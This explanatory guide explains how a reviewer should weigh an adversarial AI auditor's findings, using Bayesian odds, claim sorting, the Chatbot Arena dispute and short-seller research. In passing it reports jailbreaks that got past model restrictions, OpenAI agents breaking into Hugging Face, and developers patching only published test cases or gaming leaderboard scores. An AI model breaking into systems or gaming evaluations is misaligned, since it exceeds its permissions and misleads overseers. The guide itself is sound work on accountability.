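# How much weight to give the critical findings of an adversarial AI auditor

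## What an adversarial auditor is and what a reviewer has to decide

An adversarial auditor is a person, organisation or AI system that examines an AI system to find its faults. The reviewer is whoever receives the auditor's report and must decide how far to believe it and what to do. Suppose a hospital committee is about to buy a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. An auditor alleges that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses when users press it. The developer, meaning the organisation that built or runs the system, replies that the auditor is biased and has wanted the product to fail for years. Both claims may be true. The committee must still decide whether to buy the chatbot, reject it or wait, without test logs from either side.

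A finding is any claim in such a report that something is wrong with the system. Its weight is how much it should change the reviewer's belief that the fault exists. The developer's complaint is a good place to start, because people can mean quite different things when they call an auditor biased or adversarial.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

An auditor can be called adversarial because it tests a system by attacking it, because its interests oppose the developer's, or because it writes in a hostile tone. These traits often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another, but each also occurs alone.

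Testing an AI system by attacking it is usually called red-teaming. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* defines this as deliberately trying to make AI systems misbehave so as to expose their flaws. Red-teamers need not be hostile to the developer. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that in 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government testing bodies, examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model built by the company Anthropic. They tried jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) and obtained "answers that should have been prevented". Anthropic said it was pleased to have partnered with them.

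A critic whose interests oppose a developer's can still be polite. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the voluntary safety accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 for leaving open who may audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules on auditing would probably bring it business at the developers' expense. The article is still courteous and calls the accord encouraging. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) combines an opposed interest with a scornful tone. It criticises OpenAI's terms for outside assessors and ends by disclosing that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Its argument compares those terms with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and any reader can repeat the comparison without testing a model.

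An auditor can also be hostile to a company without competing with it or testing its models. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of dropping a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safety requirements by the time its models reached the third. The newsletter sells no rival model, and it built its case by reading successive versions of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had changed the scheme, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete then amended the article to say that a marked-up document on Anthropic's site discussed the change. It kept the accusing headline and the central, checkable point that the 2023 promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests, which the 2025 policy lacked.

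A report can be damaging without being adversarial in any of these senses. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Its objections were methodological and concerned the sample size, question wording and framing of a staff survey. According to AFP, those who doubt METR's independence, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, suspect it of being too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

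A reviewer who hears that an auditor is adversarial should therefore ask in which sense, because each sense raises a different doubt. An attack may bring out behaviour that ordinary users would never meet. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. An opposed interest may have determined which results the auditor published. A hostile manner can make a weak result seem strong or put a reader off a sound one.

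### Who does this work in 2026

- Academic groups mostly work from outside the company, and access is their weak point. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Part of their test of an evaluator's independence is whether it can attack a system without putting its access at risk.
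- Rivals have the skill, the computers and an obvious stake. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports a talk by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, on attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data and attacks that steal parts of a commercial language model. When the target of such work is another company's product, the finding comes from a competitor's payroll, whatever the researcher's own reasons.
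- Hired red teams attack a system for pay, and the developer is often the one paying. Anthropic has engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate and red-team its models, and funds that work directly.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the laboratory with some or most of an employee's access. METR has such a team at Anthropic, and Faculty's staff are to work there on similar terms.
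- AI auditors are AI systems that do the examining themselves, usually language models with tools and instructions.

Some human auditors already delegate analysis to AI, so a reviewer may receive a report that is signed by people but relies on AI judgments. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in all. According to Mother Jones, they admitted that the volume of material forced them to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they rated significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

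Government institutes, journalists and litigants make accusations too. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A state suing a company has interests opposed to the company's, but it may have obtained documents that nobody else has.

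### The accord and the embedded evaluators

More reviewers now face these reports because developers have promised to let outsiders produce them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Earlier that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to put evaluators inside their laboratories.

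The accord also creates reviewers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company is to designate an independent board committee to receive the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes what they identify. The signatories did not name a common auditor or testing method, and as Desai points out, they did not say who is qualified or what independence requires, so two committees could receive reports of very different quality under the same pledge.

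Promises of embedded access have led to arrangements with different terms. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters reports the terms in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower work and need approval to publish.

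OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, as assessors. The company says they receive material such as unreleased model versions, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. But OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to, and it can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot falls well short of Altman's offer.

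These terms affect what a reviewer can infer from an auditor's silence as much as from its accusations. If an evaluator needs the developer's permission to publish, the lack of a damaging report is weak evidence that the system is sound.

### Whether the source of a claim counts

There are two opposed answers to the committee's problem. The first is that only the accuracy of a claim counts. If a prompt gets the chatbot to give a dangerous dose, it works whether the person using it is the developer's friend or enemy. This view also has a practical argument behind it, because if a critic's interests were enough to disqualify the criticism, developers could easily dismiss nearly everyone. NPR reports one estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will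 probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

The other answer is that the source of a finding is itself evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rest on public information, which rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. Readers have to take those things on trust, so it matters who the source is. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, says that entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders would be. Anyone who accepts that a developer's interest weakens its favourable report on itself has to accept that an opposed interest can weaken an unfavourable report.

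Which side is right depends on how much the reviewer can check. Once the hospital's pharmacist has typed in the prompt and seen the dangerous dose, the auditor's grudge is irrelevant to whether the chatbot can give that answer. The grudge still matters to a claim that the chatbot does so in 40% of attempts, because the auditor chose which attempts to make and which to count. In both cases the reviewer wants to know whether the claim is accurate, and where no check is possible, the auditor's methods, record and incentives are the best available evidence. NTIA asks both that audits disclose their scope and method and that auditors be independent.

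### Four quantities in a thousand systems

Two rates can describe an auditor's record. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the auditor reports. The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases in which the auditor reports a fault anyway. The base rate is the share of all examined cases in which the fault is present, so it describes the systems rather than the auditor.

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 medical chatbots for the dosing fault, and 5% of them have it. Suppose also that the auditor flags 80% of the chatbots with the fault (its sensitivity) and 10% of those without it (its false-positive rate).

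| | Fault present | Fault absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor reports the fault | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Auditor reports no fault | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The auditor catches 40 of the 50 faulty chatbots, but 95 of the 135 developers it accuses have built a sound product, so only about 30% of its accusations are right. This happens without malice, because sound systems are so common in this example that even a modest false-positive rate produces more false accusations than true ones.

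If 30% of the chatbots have the fault and the auditor is unchanged, it makes 240 true accusations and 70 false ones, so about 77% are right. An auditor so hostile that it accuses every chatbot has a sensitivity of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%. At the original base rate, 50 of its 1,000 accusations are true, and that 5% is what the reviewer would have believed without reading anything. This arithmetic is behind the view that the source is evidence. How much a reviewer can learn from the same words depends on how readily the auditor would have written them about a sound system, which the likelihood ratio expresses as a single number.

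The prior is the probability the reviewer assigns to the fault before reading the report. The base rate is a good starting point, but the two can differ. If the hospital knows its chatbot runs on a model with a history of dosing errors, its prior should be above 5%.

Working conditions also affect the rates. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the model Astra before its release, reduced the scope of its work, and in the end got four days. Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A hurried auditor will probably miss more faults, which lowers its sensitivity. Haste may also raise the false-positive rate if nobody has time to confirm a suspicious result.

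### Believing, investigating and acting

A reviewer has to decide separately whether to believe a finding, whether to investigate it and whether to act on it. With only a 30% chance that the accusation is right, the hospital committee should not believe that its chatbot has the fault. It should almost certainly investigate, because a pharmacist can try the report's prompts in an afternoon and a wrong dose could do grave harm. It might also act before the investigation is finished, by delaying the signature or having the developer block questions about doses for a week. How probable a fault must be to justify such a step depends on how bad it would be to act on a false finding or fail to act on a true one.

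The committee can also reasonably believe a finding without acting on it. It may be convinced that the auditor was right about the version tested, then learn that the developer has since replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so the committee needs a test of the current version before it acts.

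The developer's reply is part of the investigation. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and the committee can do the same by asking which prompt, setting or dose the report got wrong. If the developer answers that the report's author is biased, the committee has a reason to lower its estimate of how likely the fault is. But that answer doesn't change how easy the prompts are to try or what a wrong dose would do to a patient.

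## Sorting the claims and checking those that can be checked

A single accusation in an audit report can contain several claims that need different checks. Suppose the auditor wrote that the hospital's chatbot recommends dangerous doses in 40% of attempts under mild pressure because the developer cut safety training to meet a launch date. The auditor would be claiming that the chatbot gave a particular dose in an exchange, that it gives dangerous doses in 40% of attempts, that the developer decided to cut the training, and that this decision caused the bad answers. A pharmacist could confirm the first claim in an afternoon without learning anything about the training.

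The reviewer should therefore begin by rewriting the report as a list of separate claims, each narrow enough that one piece of evidence could disprove it. These claims fall into four kinds, each of which needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | What to ask the auditor for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable observation: anyone with ordinary access can try it | This prompt produced this dose | Exact prompts, full transcripts, model version, date, settings, number of attempts |
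| Restricted observation: checking it takes access that the reviewer lacks | The developer removed a step from its safety training | The document or log, redacted if necessary; the access the auditor had; who else has the same access |
| Frequency claim: how often the fault occurs | 40% of attempts gave a dangerous dose | Every attempt, including the clean ones; how the auditor chose the prompts; the scoring rule and who applied it |
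| Interpretation: cause, intent or blame | The developer cut the training to meet a launch date, and this caused the bad answers | The observations behind it, the other explanations considered, and what evidence would have counted against it |

### What the requests are for

A screenshot of one bad answer rarely contains enough information to reproduce it. A chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, any hidden instructions the operator has added, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. The product may also have filters that the bare model lacks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who can only send prompts and read replies cannot study such filters separately from the model. If the pharmacist gets a refusal where the auditor got a dose, the committee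 should first find out whether they tested the same product.

Casper and colleagues also distinguish the levels of access an auditor may have, which helps with restricted observations. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

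Each level of access allows different findings. An auditor with white-box access may train a model a little further to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. The hospital cannot repeat that test by typing questions, and finding nothing with its own questions is hardly evidence against the result. It can ask the developer to repeat the test while the auditor watches, or ask another evaluator with similar access to repeat it. The hospital can also check whether the auditor had enough access to observe what the auditor claims. If an auditor with only black-box access states that the developer trained the chatbot on faulty dosing tables, the auditor has inferred this from the chatbot's answers rather than observed it, and the committee should move the claim to the interpretations.

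Frequency claims depend heavily on which prompts the auditor tried. Testers can try only a tiny part of what users might type. Casper and colleagues explain that black-box testers therefore have to pick inputs by rules of thumb, and that the results inherit the biases of that choice. A chatbot that fails on 40% of prompts written to break it may fail far less often with patients. The scoring rule can matter as much, so the committee should know whether the auditor counted a dose slightly above the recommended maximum as dangerous, and whether it counted a correct dose without a warning. The committee can give the pharmacist a random sample of the transcripts, with the auditor's scores removed, and see how often the pharmacist and the auditor agree. It also needs the runs in which the auditor found no problem, because leaving them out raises the apparent rate.

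More transcripts seldom help to check an interpretation. The same wrong dose could come from poor training, from an error in a drug reference that the chatbot looks up, or from an instruction the hospital itself wrote. These explanations lead to different predictions. For instance, if the reference is at fault, correcting it should correct the answer. Claims about intent are harder to check, because no experiment on the chatbot can reveal why a manager approved a launch date. The committee needs emails, minutes or testimony to establish that.

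Much of this information ought to be in the report already. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of disclosures, which can be a separate document or a section of the report. They want auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card itself covers six things:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
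- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on stating their limitations (1.30) and on what they had evaluated (1.25). They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, where 13 of the 20 gave no information, and 0.15 on how auditors were chosen and paid. The scores measure only how fully a report describes the work. A sound test can have a poor write-up, so a reviewer who finds these gaps should ask for the missing facts before marking the finding down. An auditor's refusal to give the prompts or the number of attempts when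 asked is a better reason to doubt the claim.

### When the test does not repeat

Suppose the pharmacist enters the auditor's prompt ten times and gets a safe answer every time. How strongly this counts against the finding depends on how often the auditor said the fault occurs. If the chatbot gives the dangerous dose with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* answers are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a claimed rate of 40%, ten safe answers would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the result is strong evidence against the claim, at least for that prompt and those settings. At 5%, they would occur about 60% of the time, so the pharmacist has learned very little. The pharmacist would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% fault at least once, and 299 runs for a 1% fault, which would still matter to a hospital with thousands of patients.

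The calculation assumes that the pharmacist is testing the same version of the model as the auditor did. If the developer has updated the model since, a clean result applies to the new version and is not evidence against the claim about the old one. Some developers keep dated versions available, so the committee can ask for the one the auditor tested. If that version is unavailable, the developer's server logs may show whether the exchange in the transcript took place.

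A clean result after an update can also make the system look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can change the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The pharmacist should therefore test the published prompts, reworded versions of them, and prompts about other medicines. If the system now answers the published prompts safely but not close variants, the developer has probably patched only the published examples.

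Auditors can prevent some of this argument. Staufer and colleagues want them to state obsolescence criteria, meaning the changes after which readers should stop relying on the result, such as substantial further training, new system components or a new context of use. Written criteria make it harder for the developer to call every small update a new product and for the auditor to keep quoting a result about a model that no longer exists.

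### The Leaderboard Illusion

A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena is a good exercise in sorting claims. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now run by the company LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. From these "battles" the site estimates a strength π for each model, using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The Arena scores are these estimates, rescaled.

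Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking favoured a handful of large companies. They drew on about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the authors work at Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models appear in the ranking, and others are at universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Cohere's Command A model stood 19th at the time, according to the news site BetaKit. The authors disclose Cohere's submissions and explain that the study grew out of the company's complaint in November 2024 that its model was getting too few battles.

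The main claims sort as follows.

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | Kind | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models had 47 | Repeatable observation | Anyone, from the leaderboard's public history |
| Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 | Restricted observation | LMArena and Meta |
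| Google's and OpenAI's models reached 34% of a day's battles, and Reka's only 3.3% | Frequency claim | LMArena; others roughly, by collecting battles |
| Testing many variants and publishing only the best one raises the score | Frequency claim, about the size of an effect | LMArena, from its votes; others by simulation |
| Training on Arena data lifts a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test | Restricted observation | Cohere, which owns the base model and part of the training data |
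| An unstated policy gave a few companies preferential treatment | Interpretation | LMArena, from its correspondence with providers |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* lists six claims as wrong. These do not include the counts of retired models or of Meta's private variants. LMArena promised to mark clearly which models it had withdrawn, which more or less concedes the claim about retired models. The figure of 27 private Meta variants is less certain than the lack of objection may suggest, because Singh and colleagues identified the models by asking them who had made them and looking for consistent answers, a method they call approximate. When the NeurIPS conference listed *The Leaderboard Illusion* later in 2025, the abstract kept the number but replaced Meta's name with "one provider".

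LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. In the paper's revised version of May 2025, Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download but whose training remains partly private. The total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Cohere made a related mistake on its web page about the study, which gives 62.8% as the share of all proprietary providers. In the paper, that is the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and Meta's Llama models are open-weight. A reviewer should take claims from the report itself rather than from its publicity.

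**The size of the advantage.** LMArena disputed the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score. It said the original plot came from a simulation whose result depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread. Its own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. The revised paper describes a different simulation, which generates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, and reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. One summary box still gives 100 points from ten variants, apparently left over from the earlier version. The revised simulation therefore doesn't support the original number, and the two sides still disagree about the size of the effect. But both accept that picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the reported score at first. LMArena has announced that if a provider tests more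 than ten models in parallel before a release, the released model's score will be provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the paper had left out the margins of error it had provided, and that the ranges overlapped. The revised paper includes the margins, roughly 20 points either way, and the ranges do overlap. The data are therefore no longer in dispute, but the two sides draw different conclusions from them. LMArena takes the overlap to mean that the copies performed equally well, which must be true because they are identical. Singh and colleagues argue that a company can exploit this random gap if it is allowed to keep the higher score. A second experiment, with two different versions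 of a larger model, gave scores of 1,097 and 1,059. That gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality, so it is weaker evidence of unfairness.

**The gain from Arena data.** Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. These versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against a rival model, a relative gain of 112% from the lowest to the highest. LMArena correctly pointed out that the test was ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, and not the live site with human voters. Singh and colleagues report in the paper that ArenaHard results track the live ranking closely, with a correlation of 98.6%. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt. The finding supports a large gain on ArenaHard, and a large gain on Chatbot Arena is plausible but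 unmeasured.

In response to the charges of preferential treatment and an unstated policy, LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said larger laboratories submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This comparison is evidence against the paper's introduction, which names OpenAI among the main beneficiaries of private testing, but it omits Meta and Google, which had the most private variants in the paper's count. Singh and colleagues inferred that only some providers knew about the option, partly because they saw no private models from academic laboratories. But those laboratories may have lacked money or unreleased models to test.

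LMArena partly settled this by promising to "explicitly state" in a future policy that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear. It had also stressed at first that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Willison objected that this misses the main problem, because a company can see all its private scores before choosing which model to release. Only LMArena's messages to providers could show who learned that they could test multiple variants, and when.

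The replies from Singh and colleagues are less orderly than LMArena's list. Sara Hooker, the paper's last author and the head of Cohere's research division, answered some of the criticisms on X and told BetaKit that she hoped for "a more substantial conversation". The clearest concessions are the revisions to the paper. Singh and colleagues kept the substance of their complaint, since their conference slides still presented the private testing, the unequal sampling, the identical-copies experiment and the silent retirements.

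There was little factual dispute about sampling. LMArena agreed that it shows some models more often, and said it favours the best ones, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. The Decoder reported that LMArena was reviewing the paper's proposals for a fairer procedure. LMArena's announced changes don't include the two recommendations that would have hurt the large companies most, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for instance at three.

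### What happens to accusations from critics who profit

One case cannot show how often critics with a stake in the outcome turn out to be right. Finance has records of several hundred cases in which short sellers publicly accused companies whose shares they had bet against. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price, so it makes money if other investors believe the accusation and the price falls. These accusations are about companies, so any lesson for AI audits is by analogy.

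Appel and Fos (2023), in *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*, collected 323 public campaigns by 53 hedge funds between 1996 and 2019. They counted a campaign as successful if later events confirmed its allegations, such as a regulator fining the company for the alleged misconduct. They did not consider the share price. By this measure, 34% succeeded. That figure covers only campaigns in a commercial database and excludes those that merely called a share overpriced. The regressions behind the results below use 171 campaigns.

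Appel and Fos called a fund's allegation verifiable if information that would prove or disprove it already existed when the fund made the allegation. A prediction that the company would lose customers to a competitor was not verifiable. The information could be in the company's private accounts, so an outsider may not be able to check a verifiable allegation. Verifiable allegations include two of the four kinds, repeatable and restricted observations.

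The table below gives the estimated difference in success between verifiable and other allegations, as the authors allowed for more and more other factors.

| Other factors included | Difference in success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 percentage points | 8.4 |
| Type of allegation | 25.0 points | 11.3 |
| Type and prominent media coverage | 24.1 points | 11.4 |
| Type, media coverage and whether the fund was an activist | 22.7 points | 11.6 |

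Combined with the overall success rate of 34%, the first row implies that about half of the verifiable allegations succeeded, compared with somewhat more than a quarter of the others. The estimated difference is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval in the first row runs from about 7 to 40 percentage points, and in the last row it is significant only at the 10% level. But the estimate barely changes when the other factors are added, and none of those factors strongly predicts success. Allegations of fraud, for example, did no better or worse than the rest.

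The gap may exist because funds are more careful when someone could prove them wrong, or because verifiable allegations are easier for later events to confirm, even if they are no more often true. Appel and Fos say the result is not mechanical, because predictions can also come true. They cite the fund Kerrisdale Capital, which argued in 2013 that the chip maker EZChip was vulnerable to competition. Six months later, EZChip's shares fell 18% when Cisco announced a rival product. This example shows that unverifiable claims can be confirmed, but not that true ones are confirmed as readily as true verifiable claims, so some of the gap may well reflect ease of confirmation.

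For allegations of fraud alone, Appel and Fos cite a 2019 working paper by Kartapanis, which found that about 30% were ultimately confirmed. His broader sample included research firms and individuals as well as funds. The two figures are close, though the studies may not have used the same standard of confirmation.

Anonymous critics seem less reliable than named ones. Mitts (2020) studied pseudonymous attacks on the investment site Seeking Alpha. Share prices fell and soon recovered, as one would expect if the attacks had temporarily misled investors. Appel and Fos found no such recovery after the hedge funds' campaigns, where the average loss was about 7% around the announcement and 10% some months later. Their explanation is that a named fund has a reputation to lose. The contrast fits that explanation, but they could not test it directly because all the funds in their sample were named.

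An auditor can also exploit a good reputation to get a false claim believed. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) describes a theoretical result in which a short seller does best by mostly telling the truth and occasionally lying, because a record of accuracy makes the next report affect the share price more. Brendel and Ryans examined 351 reports and found that the accused companies responded to only 31% of them. Companies responded more often when a report contained new evidence or the share price had dropped sharply. Those that stayed silent had fewer bad outcomes later, possibly because the reports against them were weak. A reviewer should therefore be slow to treat a developer's silence as an admission, especially if the audit report attracted little attention.

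Some of the two thirds of allegations that fall outside the 34% may still be true. An allegation can remain unconfirmed because nobody investigated, because the proof stayed in private records, because the company quietly fixed the problem, or because the study ended too soon. Companies also settle cases without admitting anything. Even if every success was a true allegation, the share of true allegations in the sample could be anywhere from 34% upwards, depending on how many others were true but unproven. Estimating how often these critics are wrong would require the number of allegations that were refuted, which Appel and Fos do not report.

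"Confirmed" is also an imprecise category. In 2012 the investor Bill Ackman called the supplements company Herbalife a pyramid scheme. Herbalife later paid $200 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled consumers, but the commission did not call it a pyramid scheme. Appel and Fos counted Ackman's campaign as a success and acknowledge that this was partly subjective. If they had split his accusation into separate claims, they could have marked the claim that Herbalife misled consumers as largely supported and the claim that it was a pyramid scheme as unresolved.

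The hospital committee can keep a similar list, marking each claim confirmed, refuted or unresolved and noting what would resolve the open ones. The allegation that the developer cut safety training to meet a launch date may stay unresolved for years, until the documents come out through a lawsuit or a former employee. The committee doesn't need to wait for that. Before buying, it has to know whether the current chatbot recommends dangerous doses, and the pharmacist can test that now.

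## Working out how far a finding should change belief

The committee may have to form a view before the pharmacist has finished testing, and one test may not settle the matter anyway. It needs a way to get from what it believed before the report to what it should believe now. Bayes' rule provides one, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds in place of probabilities. The odds of a fault are the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

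odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this report if the fault is real, divided by the probability of receiving it if the system is sound. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, a higher ratio raises it and a lower one reduces it. The auditor of the thousand chatbots accused 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, so its accusations have a ratio of 8. With a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, the odds after an accusation are 8 to 19. That is a probability of about 30%, the same answer as counting the chatbots gives.

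### An auditor that may or may not be reliable

That calculation needs the auditor's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which reviewers seldom have. In their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offer a simple model for a source whose record is unknown. Their early paper *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes a partly reliable source as more reliable than a randomizer but less reliable than a truth-teller.

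Applied to an auditor, the model works as follows. With probability *r* the auditor is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise it reports a fault with probability *a*, whatever the facts. If the fault is real, the auditor accuses with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the system is sound, only an unreliable auditor accuses, with probability (1 − *r*)*a*. The likelihood ratio of an accusation is therefore

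(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

The number *r* measures how much the reviewer trusts the auditor's work, and *a* describes the direction of the auditor's bias when that work is bad.

Suppose the hospital committee gives the dosing fault a prior of 20% and thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor is reliable (*r* = 0.5). A neutral auditor, when unreliable, accuses at random half the time (*a* = 0.5). The ratio is then 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and an accusation raises the committee's belief from 20% to 43%. A hostile auditor accuses every time it is unreliable (*a* = 1), so the ratio falls to 1 / 0.5 = 2 and belief rises only to 33%.

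Accounting for the auditor's hostility lowers the probability that the accusation is true by about ten percentage points, but the accusation is still evidence. In this model, the likelihood ratio stays above 1 as long as there is any chance that the auditor is reliable. To persuade the committee to ignore the report altogether, the developer has to argue that *r* is close to zero, which evidence of a grudge does not establish.

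Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show that the strength of the evidence and the reliability of its source combine into one likelihood ratio, and that a partly reliable source can raise belief only so far, however strong the evidence it claims to have. If the committee has to take the auditor's word that the tests took place, the likelihood ratio is limited to 3 for the neutral auditor and 2 for the hostile one, whether the report describes ten failed attempts or ten thousand. To reach 90% on the auditor's word alone, the committee would need to put *r* at about 95% for the neutral auditor and 97% for the hostile one. The limit doesn't apply to a transcript that the committee can reproduce, because the evidence no longer depends on the auditor.

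People seem to grasp this roughly. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues. In one, about whether a new drug was safe, the speaker cited either one or fifty experiments that had found no side effects, and had read about them in either the journal *Science* or a circular email from "wowee.com". Both the amount of evidence and its source affected how convincing the students found the argument. Stronger evidence also made more difference when the source was good, as one would expect if the two factors multiply.

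### Adding an independent check

Now the pharmacist runs a test that detects the fault 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The committee multiplies its odds by the ratio for the result it gets. The table gives the results for the main example and for auditors the committee trusts less or more, all with a prior of 20%.

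| Chance that the auditor is reliable (*r*) | Chance that it accuses if unreliable (*a*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the accusation | After the check confirms it | After the check fails to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1.5 | 27% | 87% | 4% |
| 20% | 100% | 1.25 | 24% | 85% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 3 | 43% | 93% | 7% |
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 33% | 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 9 | 69% | 98% | 19% |
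| 80% | 100% | 5 | 56% | 96% | 12% |

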